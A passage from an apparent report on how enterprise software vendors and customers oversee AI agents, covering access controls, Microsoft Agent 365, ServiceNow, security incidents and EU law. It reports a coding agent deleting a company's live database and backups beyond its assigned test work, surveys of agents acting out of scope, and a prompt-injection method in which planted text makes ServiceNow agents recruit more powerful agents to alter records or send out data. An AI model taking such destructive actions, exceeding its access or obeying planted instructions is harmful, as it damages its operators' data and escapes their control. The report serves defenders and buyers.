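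Until September 2025, any Salesforce user could potentially connect an outside program (a "connected app") that the company's administrator had never installed, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks*. Criminals were tricking employees into giving them access, and one careless approval could expose a company's customer records.

Salesforce then blocked uninstalled apps for most users. SearchUnify's *Salesforce Connected App Usage Restrictions Are Coming* notes that customers can't switch this restriction off, so it is stricter than Microsoft's default for MFA. But Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) describes several ways round it. Users who had already authorised an app could generally keep using it, unless it relied on the "device flow", where a user approves a connection by typing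 in a short code. Administrators can also give trusted staff a permission to approve uninstalled apps, and a broader permission covers even apps that the administrator has blocked. A company that grants these permissions freely will have almost as little protection as it had before the restriction.

The new restriction is also limited because approved apps continue to work. The month before, between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, a chat tool for sales teams made by Salesloft, to export large volumes of data from Salesforce customers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025). The restriction would probably not have stopped them, because customers had approved Drift.

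Snowflake's customers had a similar problem in April 2026. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers via Anodot Third-Party SaaS Integration* (2026) describes how thieves broke into Anodot, which connects to its clients' cloud services, and stole its tokens. Most of the resulting thefts were from Snowflake customers, though Snowflake said few were affected. Snowflake had scheduled MFA to be mandatory by then for anyone signing in to its main web interface with a password.

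The thieves may have turned to tokens because passwords had become less useful, or they may have preferred tokens anyway, since one break-in at a connected company can give access to many customers' accounts. Either way, a default that protects people's sign-ins does not stop thieves from using stolen tokens. Of these cases, the Salesforce restriction is the closest to a control on outside agents, but its effect is the hardest to judge because Salesforce's guide to it contains no figures on thefts or blocked apps.

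### Safeguards that interrupt work

Vendors often delay or soften a safeguard because it stops customers from doing necessary work. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft suspended the macro block in early July 2022 and resumed it later that month with clearer instructions. Snowflake changed its timetable after customers complained that the timetable was too complicated. Keboola, a data company that partners with Snowflake, postponed the final stage until September 2026 for the accounts it runs. Keboola's *Action Required* explains that many customers would have been on holiday in August and unable to fix anything that broke.

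These are good reasons for delaying a few weeks, but they are less convincing for delaying a year, because attackers can use the old setting in the meantime.

Customers may also turn off a vendor's security defaults if they break their work. The Register noted that Microsoft's defaults were "all or nothing", so a company with one old program that couldn't handle the new sign-in might have to give up the protection for all its staff. Snowflake made a narrower exception, a temporary category for programs that still needed passwords, so it could start requiring MFA from people without breaking every automated process at the same time. A vendor that imposes limits on agents will need a similar exception, with an end date, or customers will look for a way to turn off all the limits.

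Vendors could also measure these effects much better than they have. Snowflake planned to enforce each of its last two stages over about three months, with different dates for different accounts. If it chose the dates at random, it could compare accounts that already had the requirement with those still waiting, counting thefts to measure protection and support requests to measure how much work the change had disrupted. Nobody would wait more than three months longer than they otherwise might, and outsiders would no longer have to rely on comparisons between old tenants and new ones.

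### Mistakes without an attacker

All these safeguards have a setting that suits almost every customer. Hardly any company, for example, wants strangers to read its payroll contacts. The same is true of some controls on AI agents, such as keeping a record of every change an agent makes or requiring a second approval for new bank details. Even allowing for the weak evidence, past experience is a fairly strong reason for vendors to turn these controls on by default, because the customers who most need them are the least likely to do it themselves.

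The right value for other settings depends on the business. An airline might reasonably let an agent refund €500 without human approval, while a bakery that did the same could lose a week's profit in an afternoon. The vendor can set a low default limit, but it has to let customers raise it, and the bakery can do that as easily as the airline.

Security settings also do little about an agent's ordinary mistakes. Neither MFA nor a block on unknown apps will stop an agent with its own valid identity from booking an invoice to the wrong account. The vendor may not notice the mistake either. Microsoft's specialists could often tell from the logs whether an attacker had entered an account, but to recognise a wrong booking they would need to know what the customer had bought and why.

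This makes it harder to know whether a default for agents is working. A vendor could require approval for every payment above a certain amount and count how many the reviewers rejected. If they rejected almost none, the agent might be very accurate, or the reviewers might have stopped reading. To tell which, someone at the customer would have to check a sample of the approved payments against the orders.

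## What can a customer see, restrict and stop?

Before anyone can check a sample of an agent's payments, the customer must know the agent exists and be able to find its records. Vendors now sell administrators separate products for this. Microsoft's product, Agent 365, went on general sale on 1 May 2026. It keeps a register of a company's agents, gives them identities and connects them to the security tools Microsoft already sells for people and devices.

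### What Agent 365 costs and what comes free

Agent 365 has a list price of $15 per user per month. It is also included in Microsoft 365 E7, which is $99 per user per month, but not in the E3 and E5 subscriptions. Microsoft charges by the person, however many agents that person has. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), employees need a licence if they let an agent act with their access, and so does anyone who owns, sponsors or manages an agent that has separate access. At the list price, a company with 1,000 such people would pay $180,000 a year.

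Many companies would have to buy other licenses before adding Agent 365. Large customers can add it only to E5, or to E3 with two extra security suites. In one of Microsoft's examples, a company that has E3 and Copilot for 5,000 employees can't license Agent 365 for any of them.

Some of the functions come with an ordinary Microsoft cloud subscription, according to Microsoft's licensing pages:

| Task | Without an Agent 365 licence | With a licence |
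|---|---|---|
| Listing agents | Register, identities, basic usage figures | Map of how agents connect, agents from outside platforms |
| Limiting data and tools | Choice of who may use each agent | Blocked tools, access rules, data loss prevention |
| Approving | Approval of an agent before its release | Standard policies for each approved agent |
| Reading logs | Audit logs and searches for legal cases | Advanced usage figures, searches for threats |
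| Stopping | Blocking or deleting an agent | Automatic blocking of threats |
| Testing | None listed | None listed |

An administrator who checks the register every week could do a fair amount with the free functions. But they mostly depend on someone checking the register and acting, while many of the paid functions apply a rule automatically, which is what a small firm with nobody watching the register needs most.

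Microsoft doesn't always make clear whether a function is included or needs a licence. It lists audit logs as both. It also lists finding and blocking unapproved agents on employees' computers as included, but explains further down that its security software can't detect such agents without E5 or the equivalent suites. A customer that plans to rely on either function should first confirm the licence requirements with Microsoft.

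### Finding the agents

The register can show who published an agent, who owns it, what it may access and how much people use it. It covers agents that employees build with Microsoft's tools as well as those from Microsoft and its partners. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May. That figure shows how fast agents are spreading, but an agent can be registered without anyone having looked at it.

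Administrators can also connect outside platforms, so that agents built in Salesforce, for example, appear in the same list. In the November release, Microsoft began giving these agents identities in Entra, its user directory. It planned to finish adding support in December, still as a preview, for a set of platforms that included Salesforce, SAP, Oracle and ServiceNow but not Workday.

Each agent identity has its own permissions and sign-in record. Microsoft creates identities from a "blueprint", which several agents can share. If all of a company's sales assistants use the same blueprint, for example, an administrator can remove a permission from all of them in one step.

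The register still has gaps. It shows unfinished agents only if someone is building them in Copilot Studio, one of Microsoft's several tools for making agents. According to a footnote in the Microsoft blog post *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026), some platforms supply only part of the information about an agent. Administrators have to set up each outside connection, and Microsoft's instructions from June had them refresh the list manually, so it would have omitted agents created since the last refresh. The largest customers also cannot filter the map by usage, which Microsoft supports only in tenants with fewer than 4,000 agents.

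Agents that employees install on their own computers are harder to find. At the May launch, Microsoft could detect only one, OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices of customers in an early-access programme. It planned to add others, including Claude Code, and announced wider coverage in November. An agent used on an employee's private laptop would presumably still go undetected.

Many companies don't have a list of their AI agents that they trust. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or evaluating agents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. Cequence Security, which sponsored the survey, sells protection for agents and gains from alarming results. But the respondents had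 little reason to exaggerate a shortcoming in their own departments. Smaller firms, which the survey left out, may well be worse off.

### Inherited permissions

An agent that works on an employee's behalf usually inherits that employee's permissions. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, shows people only files they already have permission to view. This keeps the agent out of files that the company has properly restricted, but many files aren't. An employee may share a folder with the whole company to save time, or a project group may keep its access for years after the project ends.

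*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a *Fortune* article, describes a comic sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals, and Copilot finds a restructuring plan and tells her that her job ends in February. Microsoft calls this kind of oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

Michael Bargury told *Fortune* that his company, Zenity, had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access. He gave no number, and Zenity sells monitoring for agents, but the explanation is convincing. Files shared too widely used to be fairly safe because finding them took hours of searching that most people wouldn't do. An agent can search everything its user is allowed to open within seconds, so the company loses that protection even though no permission has changed.

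The problem is worse when the agent can also change records. If an employee in accounts still has permissions from an earlier job in purchasing, an agent acting for that employee could order goods and then approve the invoice in one task, because that is the quickest way to finish.

Giving the agent its own identity avoids this, since the administrator can limit its access to what the job requires. But an employee may then be able to get information through the agent that they couldn't open directly. Pozin and Baroudi warn about agents whose tools run with the credentials of the person who built them. If a finance director builds such an agent and shares it with a trainee, the trainee's questions may run with the director's access. Security teams with an Agent 365 licence can search for agents set up this way, though the function was in preview in May.

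Companies still need to clean up permissions under either arrangement, and few seem to have done it. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents the least access that would do the job, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

In the survey, 65% of respondents said they had seen an agent act "outside its intended scope or authorized access", according to TechInformed's account of the wording. That could mean anything from opening an irrelevant folder to sending money. The 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss. The 29% figure is more useful than the total, but it doesn't show how serious the effects were or how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

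### Limiting data and tools

With an Agent 365 licence, an administrator can allow or block particular tools for the whole tenant. Blocking the connection to an outside file store, for example, would stop every agent covered by the rule from using it. Administrators can also set data loss prevention rules, which might stop an agent from emailing a confidential file outside the company. These rules can fail if the software has a bug. *Fortune* notes that a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise some confidential emails despite such a rule.

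Tool controls are also fairly coarse. An agent allowed to use a payments tool can pay €50 or €50,000 unless the finance system sets a limit, and Microsoft's list of Agent 365 functions doesn't mention payment amounts. The customer therefore has to set the important financial limits in its ERP system, where they also apply to people.

Conditional Access, another licensed function, checks an agent when it tries to reach a system and can block it if the agent or its user looks risky. In May it was generally available for agents acting on an employee's behalf and in preview for agents with their own access. Such checks are still uncommon. In the EMA survey, only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authorisation when it acted, while the others relied on standing permissions, inherited access or periodic reviews.

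### Approving an agent and approving its actions

Agent 365 lets an administrator approve an agent before colleagues can use it. The administrator sees which data the agent can reach and which permissions it requests, then publishes or rejects it. Only people with one of two senior administrator roles can do this. Others can see that a request is waiting but can't act on it.

This is a sensible check on what enters the company, but the administrator approves the agent only once and may never see its work. People approve individual actions, such as the drafts that Microsoft's Payables Agent prepares, in the business software, if they approve them at all. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot requires approval of its agents' actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it.

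Microsoft also encourages customers to give every agent a sponsor, a named employee who is responsible for its access. Having a named contact is better than having none, but Microsoft sets no limit on how many agents one licensed person can oversee, and a sponsor with 2,000 agents can do little to supervise them. Because customers pay per person, they also save money by naming fewer sponsors.

### Reading the logs

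Administrators can filter sign-in records to show only agents. Legal and compliance staff can search conversations between agents and people, and see which documents an agent opened. Microsoft's security software checks for six kinds of suspicious behaviour, including sudden increases in sign-ins and attempts to reach unfamiliar systems.

These checks can detect a stolen identity or an agent that opens the wrong files, but they do little to catch ordinary mistakes. An agent that records a €40,000 repair as the purchase of a new machine still signs in normally and opens the usual records.

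Several of Agent 365's usage figures start only when the customer activates its licences, so they won't cover an incident that happened before the company bought the product. Licensed customers can set how long Microsoft's compliance software keeps conversations with agents. A longer period could help an auditor who asks in April about a booking from January, if the software covers the agent involved. In the EMA survey, just over 46% of respondents said they couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days.

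### Stopping one agent or all of them

The administrator's page has a "Block" button for each agent, but its effect depends on the tool used to build the agent. Blocking an agent made in Copilot Studio affects it in Copilot, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 applications. Blocking one made in SharePoint or in Foundry, Microsoft's toolkit for developers, affects only whether it is available in Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's instructions. If a company's developers have also connected a Foundry agent to the order system, the agent may well keep working there after an administrator blocks it.

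To stop that agent, the administrator can disable its identity in Entra, which prevents it from getting new tokens. The administrator can also disable all the blueprint's agents together. The closest thing to an emergency switch for all agents is a policy that refuses tokens to every agent identity in the tenant, including any created later. Microsoft requires a further licence for this policy and notes that people can still create new identities while it is on. An agent may be able to keep using a token it already holds until the token expires.

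Microsoft recommends first running such a policy in a mode that only reports what it would block. This is no use during an emergency, so a company should do it beforehand and also find out which work would stop. If agents handle the payroll, an administrator may hesitate to use the switch just before payday, much as SAP's customers hesitated to close connections that deliveries might have depended on. Stopping an agent also doesn't finish or reverse a task it has half completed.

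Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their 2025 Index. They found none for four agents that could run by themselves, including HubSpot's and IBM's. On some enterprise platforms, customers could stop an agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing that one from use. About a third of the EMA respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.

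### Testing before use

Microsoft's list of Agent 365 functions includes nothing for testing whether an agent does its job correctly. Customers who look for the vendor's own test results often find little. The Index has eight entries on safety for each agent, covering topics such as its safeguards, internal safety tests, outside tests and known incidents. It found no public information for 69 of the 104 entries (66%) on the 13 enterprise agents, compared with 44% of entries on chat assistants with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent.

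The researchers used only public sources and didn't test the agents, so the 69 gaps measure how much vendors publish, not how safe their agents are. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. A large customer may get test results under a confidentiality agreement, but a small customer can't see more than the researchers did and has much less time to look.

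Vendors more often publish security certificates. These can show that a vendor manages its data centres and staff access properly, but not how often an agent books an invoice to the wrong account.

Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had optional safeguards that the customer could set up, but no documented sandboxing or containment. Sandboxing means running an agent in a closed environment where its mistakes can't affect anything else. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot's agents mostly work inside the company's own databases, which creates a "natural sandbox" and limits harm to outsiders. This does little to reduce the risk from an ERP agent, because the company's own accounts are what most need protecting.

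The Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and some of this has since changed. Agent 365 went on general sale four months later. Microsoft has also introduced Windows 365 for Agents, a form of containment that gives agents separate cloud computers where the customer controls what the agents can do. It costs an extra $0.40 per hour for each machine. When Microsoft announced it in May, it was a preview available only in the US. Customers now have more controls, but they still lack good evidence of how well the controls work. Pozin and Baroudi's long account of the May release, for example, gives no figures on how many attacks the threat detection stops or how often it blocks legitimate work.

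Even a vendor that published everything couldn't test the agent a customer runs, because the customer supplies part of it. In Staufer and colleagues' HubSpot example, the vendor writes a template for the instructions and its software selects the model, while the customer fills in the template and decides what triggers the agent. If the agent sends a client the wrong offer, the cause may lie in how the two parts interact, and neither company has all the evidence. Staufer and colleagues warn that tests of the underlying model may give buyers false assurance, because much depends on the agent's tools and how freely it can use them.

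The customer can still test the result. An accounts department could take 200 old invoices that it knows were booked correctly, including the awkward ones, and have the agent process them in a copy of the system. Comparing the agent's entries with the originals might take a couple of days. The department would need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model, so it would help to keep the invoices and the correct entries together.

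### ServiceNow's alternative

ServiceNow, whose platform handles IT requests and other internal services, has a rival product called AI Control Tower, which it also wants customers to use for other vendors' agents. ERP Today's *ServiceNow Advances Enterprise AI Through Integrations with Microsoft* describes plans to connect AI Control Tower to Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot Studio, so that a company could apply the same policies to agents on both vendors' platforms.

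The two products therefore overlap considerably. A ServiceNow agent that works in Microsoft 365 also has to satisfy Microsoft's publishing rules, and both systems record its usage, according to Technology Record's *ServiceNow expands AI Control Tower integration with Microsoft Agent 365*. A second check may catch problems that the first misses, but it can also lead each team to assume that the other has checked properly. A company with both products should therefore decide which register is authoritative and who can stop an agent that appears in both.

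ServiceNow's controls are harder to judge. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* entry describes settings for who can run an agent and which data it can use, a way for the agent to ask for approval, and a log of its decisions. The researchers found no public information on containment, safety evaluations or outside tests. Under emergency stops, the entry repeats its text about how the agent displays its reasoning, apparently by mistake, so buyers should ask ServiceNow to demonstrate whether a customer can halt an agent partway through a task.

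### What only the customer knows

Some of the information needed for oversight isn't in any vendor's product. Suppose a cleaning firm sends a company two identical invoices every month because it cleans two offices. A check for duplicates would flag the second invoice, and an agent that had learned to reject duplicates would leave it unpaid. The accounts clerk knows why there are two invoices but may never have written the reason down.

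The customer also knows its staff. It can find out that an approver is about to go on leave, that a manager is married to a supplier, or that a colleague approves everything within five seconds. Segregation of duties depends on facts like these. Software can check that two different people approved a payment, but not whether one of them always does what the other asks.

Companies also differ in which mistakes they can tolerate. For a food importer, a wrong batch number could mean recalling the wrong product, while a builders' merchant might correct the same mistake the following week. A law firm would much rather book ten invoices to the wrong account than email one document to the wrong client. A vendor that measures its agent's accuracy across all customers would probably count each of these mistakes as one error. Only the customer can decide which actions need a second person's approval,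 and it has to decide before the agent starts work, because the people who know which mistakes are serious may later move to other jobs.

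## When controls failed, who noticed and who fixed them?

Even a customer that chooses its rules carefully depends on the vendor's software to apply them. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails even though customers had set policies to keep it away from them. For comparison, the security company AppOmni found two problems at ServiceNow. One was a default that let a customer's agents call on each other in ways an outsider could abuse. The other was a flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-12420, that let an outsider impersonate an employee.

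| | Copilot and confidential emails | ServiceNow's agent teams | CVE-2025-12420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the control | Customer | ServiceNow, by default | ServiceNow |
| Who could see it fail | Microsoft, or a customer that tested it | A customer that studied its agents' settings | ServiceNow, and hardly any customers |
| Who noticed | Customers | AppOmni | AppOmni |
| Who could repair it | Microsoft | ServiceNow, or each customer for itself | ServiceNow, though some customers had to install the update |
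| How long it took | Repair still incomplete 30 days after the first reported date | ServiceNow kept the default | Most hosted customers had the update by the end of the month AppOmni reported it |
| What the vendor told customers | That Copilot was "improperly summarizing" emails | That the system worked as intended, with clearer warnings | Public notice about ten weeks after the main repair |

### A policy that Copilot ignored

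Companies can label an email or document "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that the policy failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue". Customers had set up the policy correctly, so an administrator who checked the settings would have found nothing wrong.

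Tony Redmond, who runs the site and has long written guides for Microsoft 365 administrators, learned of the problem only from a reader's comment, even though his own tenant was among those affected.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros. Microsoft later listed the problem as ongoing since that date, but The Stack was unsure whether this was when the first complaints arrived or when an update broke the policy. Microsoft logged the fault on 3 February and, according to an alert log that The Stack saw, had found the cause and begun to deploy a fix within three hours. On 20 February the fix had reached most, but not all, affected environments, TechInformed (2026) reported.

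Finding the cause took an afternoon at most, but about two weeks passed before Microsoft logged the fault, and distributing the fix took more than two weeks. Customers couldn't shorten either delay. They could have withheld Copilot from staff who handle sensitive emails, but only if they had known of a reason to.

Microsoft's first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which could easily mean that the summaries were bad. The Stack suggests that this bland wording is why the problem went largely unnoticed until the news site BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. Microsoft didn't disclose how many tenants or emails the fault affected, or when it entered the software.

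The harm was probably small for most companies. Microsoft told The Stack that nobody gained access to information they couldn't already open, which is plausible because the emails were in the folders of the people who wrote them. But Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies had "remained intact" is hard to accept, because the policy existed to keep Copilot away from these emails, whoever was asking. A law firm that had promised not to put a client's affairs through an AI system could have broken that promise without knowing.

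Customers can easily test such a policy. Redmond sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential and asked Copilot what it knew about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft had already repaired his tenant by then, but a company that ran the same test every week would probably have caught the fault in January. Microsoft could have caught it too, since, as Redmond points out, the Sent Items folder is an obvious place to check. A test by Microsoft would also have been far more useful, because an error in shared code can affect many customers at once.

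### A default that ServiceNow kept

ServiceNow's agents behaved as ServiceNow had designed them to. According to The Hacker News (2025), the platform by default groups a customer's agents into one team and makes each agent visible to the others when the customer publishes it. This helps when, for example, an agent that sorts incoming requests needs to pass one to an agent that can update records.

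A request from outside the company may contain text written to manipulate the AI agent that reads it, a technique known as prompt injection. AppOmni showed that such text could lead a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one, which could then change records or send out data. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

Ordinary permissions don't help much here. Unless the customer configures them differently, the agents inherit the access of the employee who started the task, who may be a senior administrator, rather than the access of whoever wrote the text. The employee could have taken any of the resulting actions, so the actions may not look suspicious in a log.

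ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended and revised its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. It wouldn't make any other changes, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*. Microsoft first gave a similar answer about public lists in Power Apps, then changed that default within about two months. ServiceNow has a better argument than Microsoft had, because many customers want their agents to work together. But it could have kept agent teams and required an administrator to add powerful agents to them.

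Customers therefore had to fix the problem themselves. The Hacker News lists several steps: making powerful agents wait for a person's approval, turning off a setting that can override this supervision, dividing agents into separate teams by task, and watching them for odd behaviour. These steps are sensible, but an administrator has to know which agents are powerful and must have read the revised documentation. People rarely change defaults, so many customers have probably done nothing. Unlike the Copilot fault, this problem has no end date, because ServiceNow doesn't consider anything broken.

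AppOmni described a demonstration, not a theft from a customer. The weakness isn't limited to ServiceNow. Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that Salesforce's agents had also exposed customer data to prompt injection.

### A flaw repaired before the announcement

ServiceNow accepted that CVE-2025-12420 was a flaw and responded to it very differently. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), describes how someone without a login could impersonate a user and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) reports AppOmni's warning that an attacker posing as an administrator could have used AI agents to create new accounts with lasting access.

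Customers could hardly have prevented this. The faulty connection didn't enforce multi-factor authentication, so even a company that required it from every employee was exposed. Limits that customers set on what agents could do might have reduced the damage, but ServiceNow alone created the flaw that allowed access.

AppOmni reported the flaw in October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, according to Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026), and published the flaw on 12 January 2026. It had a good reason to wait, because attackers can learn where to look from an announcement while some customers are still exposed. But during those 74 days, customers who didn't know about the flaw had no reason to search their records for signs that someone had already used it.

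Customers that ran their own copies of the software had to install the update themselves. AppOmni said that hosted customers needed to do nothing, but ServiceNow wrote in the catalogue entry that it had also supplied updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations", and it urged anyone who hadn't applied one to do so. A large company with a heavily customised system would have been wise to check whether it had an update to apply.

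There is no public evidence that anyone abused the flaw. ServiceNow said in January that it knew of no cases, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" two days after publication. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure* noted in July 2026 that CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used contained only two from ServiceNow, both of which the company had patched in 2024. This is fairly reassuring but not conclusive, because an intruder's actions would probably have appeared under the impersonated employee's name.

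### Hosted customers and everyone else

A later ServiceNow flaw, CVE-2026-6875, shows more clearly how much faster a vendor can repair systems it runs itself. The flaw was in the platform the agents run on, not in the agents' behaviour. The security company Searchlight Cyber reported it on 1 April 2026, and ServiceNow protected its hosted customers within about 24 hours, according to experts quoted in SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*. Customers running their own copies got a patch on 13 July, 103 days after the report.

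Customers who hosted ServiceNow's software themselves weren't to blame for the three-month wait. They controlled their own machines but couldn't rewrite ServiceNow's code, so they depended on the vendor almost as much as hosted customers did, and they got its help much later. One expert defended the three months as reasonable for a flaw that was hard to fix cleanly. Another thought vendors were assigning fewer engineers to self-hosted software because the business is moving to the cloud.

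Customers had little time to install the patch. On 17 July, four days after its release, a firm called Defused detected someone using the flaw. Defused first thought the intruder had found a new method, but then corrected itself, saying the code was identical to a demonstration Searchlight Cyber had published. SecurityWeek therefore raised the possibility that security researchers were looking for unprotected systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) also mentioned exploitation, but it relied on public reports, so it doesn't settle the question. ServiceNow said it had seen no evidence of this activity on the systems it hosts.

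On 5 June 2026, ServiceNow updated its hosted systems to fix another flaw, which could give outsiders more access than intended, and contacted the affected customers directly. Those customers still had to find out which tables someone had queried and whether those tables contained passwords or tokens (TechInformed, 2026).

### An agent that deleted a database

None of these failures began with an agent choosing the wrong action by itself. The best-documented case of that kind from 2026 involved a programming tool and a cloud hosting service, not an enterprise platform, but the customer and vendor played similar roles.

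PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent, which ran in the code editor Cursor and reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working on a test version. It used a token with broad permissions to send the delete command to Railway, which hosted the data.

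PocketOS could detect the deletion without monitoring software because its customers' bookings had disappeared. It couldn't restore the data itself, but Railway had done so by 27 April. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway already delayed some deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. Deletion commands sent by other programs bypassed the delay and took effect at once, until Railway extended the delay to cover them.

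A narrower token or a more careful agent would have prevented the accident, but Railway's change is more dependable because it works whether the command comes from an agent, a tired employee or a thief. Railway can also apply it without knowing anything about car rental. Enterprise vendors could do the same for deleted records, but not for payments already sent.

Meta dealt with a mistake of its own more quickly. An internal agent gave an engineer bad advice, and following it exposed sensitive company and user data to staff who shouldn't have seen it. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to SecurityBrief. Meta operated the agent, held the data and employed the engineer, so it didn't have to persuade another company that something was wrong.

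### What so few cases can show

AppOmni has a commercial interest in both ServiceNow problems it found. In November 2025, the month the press reported on the agent teams, AppOmni (2025) launched a product to protect ServiceNow's agents from prompt injection. AppOmni's research chief later called CVE-2025-12420 "the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date". ServiceNow's own severity score confirms that the flaw was serious, but nobody independent has confirmed that it was the most severe.

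The bigger problem is that such firms look for ways an attacker could get in, because they sell protection against attacks. Nobody has a similar incentive to check another company's accounts for repairs that an agent recorded as new machines.

Larger collections have the same bias. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public reports on behalf of Cyera, another company that sells security for AI. They identified 344 cases of harm relevant to businesses, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Agents deleted data or code in 65 cases, mostly while programming. Only 23 cases involved damage that was invisible at first, such as invented records. Silent errors may really be rarer than deletions, but it seems at least as likely that people seldom notice them and hardly ever publish them when they do.

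The three main categories also add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and the article describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Railway had recovered it a month earlier. The collection is useful as evidence of what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often failures happen.

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The monitoring firm Zenity commissioned the survey, and an "incident" could be minor. Still, even if the true figure is a tenth of that, the public has heard about very few of these incidents.

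Copilot's customers configured their policy correctly and it still failed, so careful administration isn't enough. ServiceNow knew that its default was open to abuse and kept it, so a vendor that learns of a risk won't necessarily remove it for everyone. These few cases can't show whether vendors or customers fail more often, because nobody knows how many controls worked or how many failed unnoticed.

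Vendors could publish some of the missing numbers without waiting for a law to require it. For each failure, they could report when it began, how many tenants it affected, and whether a customer, a researcher or their own staff found it. Microsoft must have at least some of this information for the Copilot fault, because it contacted some of the affected users in February.

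## What does the law require of vendors and customers?

Most of the rules that now apply to AI agents in business software were written to address other problems, such as unfair hiring, products that are easy to hack, or banks that depend on a few suppliers. They therefore cover some agents closely and others hardly at all. A rule can change what every customer gets by default, give the customer a new duty, or only require documentation. Since administrators seldom change settings, a rule that changes a default should protect many more companies than one that depends on each company to act.

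| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it changes for agents in business software |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, telling people they are dealing with AI | Applies since August 2026 | The product, for every customer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Applies from December 2027 | The product and the customer's duties, for a short list of uses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Applies in full from December 2027 | Default settings, mainly in software that customers install |
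| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Applies since January 2025 | Duties for banks and insurers, and supervision of some of their vendors |
| Guidance from six security agencies | Published in May 2026 | Nothing by itself, because it is advice |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Safety teams and audits at six AI companies |

### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses to people's health, safety and rights. It bans a few practices, attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems and few to the rest. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For an agent built into an enterprise platform, these are normally the vendor and the customer.

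The EU AI Act does not define agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it doesn't need to, because its definitions of AI systems and models already cover them. But the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that by early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while they run.

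Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. A vendor acting as the provider could meet part of this duty by building in safeguards that protect every customer, or by specifying measures that each customer, as the deployer, has to carry out. The requirement that people can stop the system is probably the clearest gain, since some agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had no documented stop function.

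Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them, and people have a right to know when such a system helps make a decision about them.

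These are real duties for the customer, but it could meet many of them without effectively overseeing the agent. The Act doesn't limit how many decisions one overseer may handle in a day. An employer could assign a trained person, keep every log, and still have nobody who reads what the agent produces.

### Why an invoice agent is not high-risk

Apart from AI in regulated products, the high-risk rules apply only to listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing. The Commission can amend the list. In Nannini and colleagues' survey of common agents, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, rather than companies.

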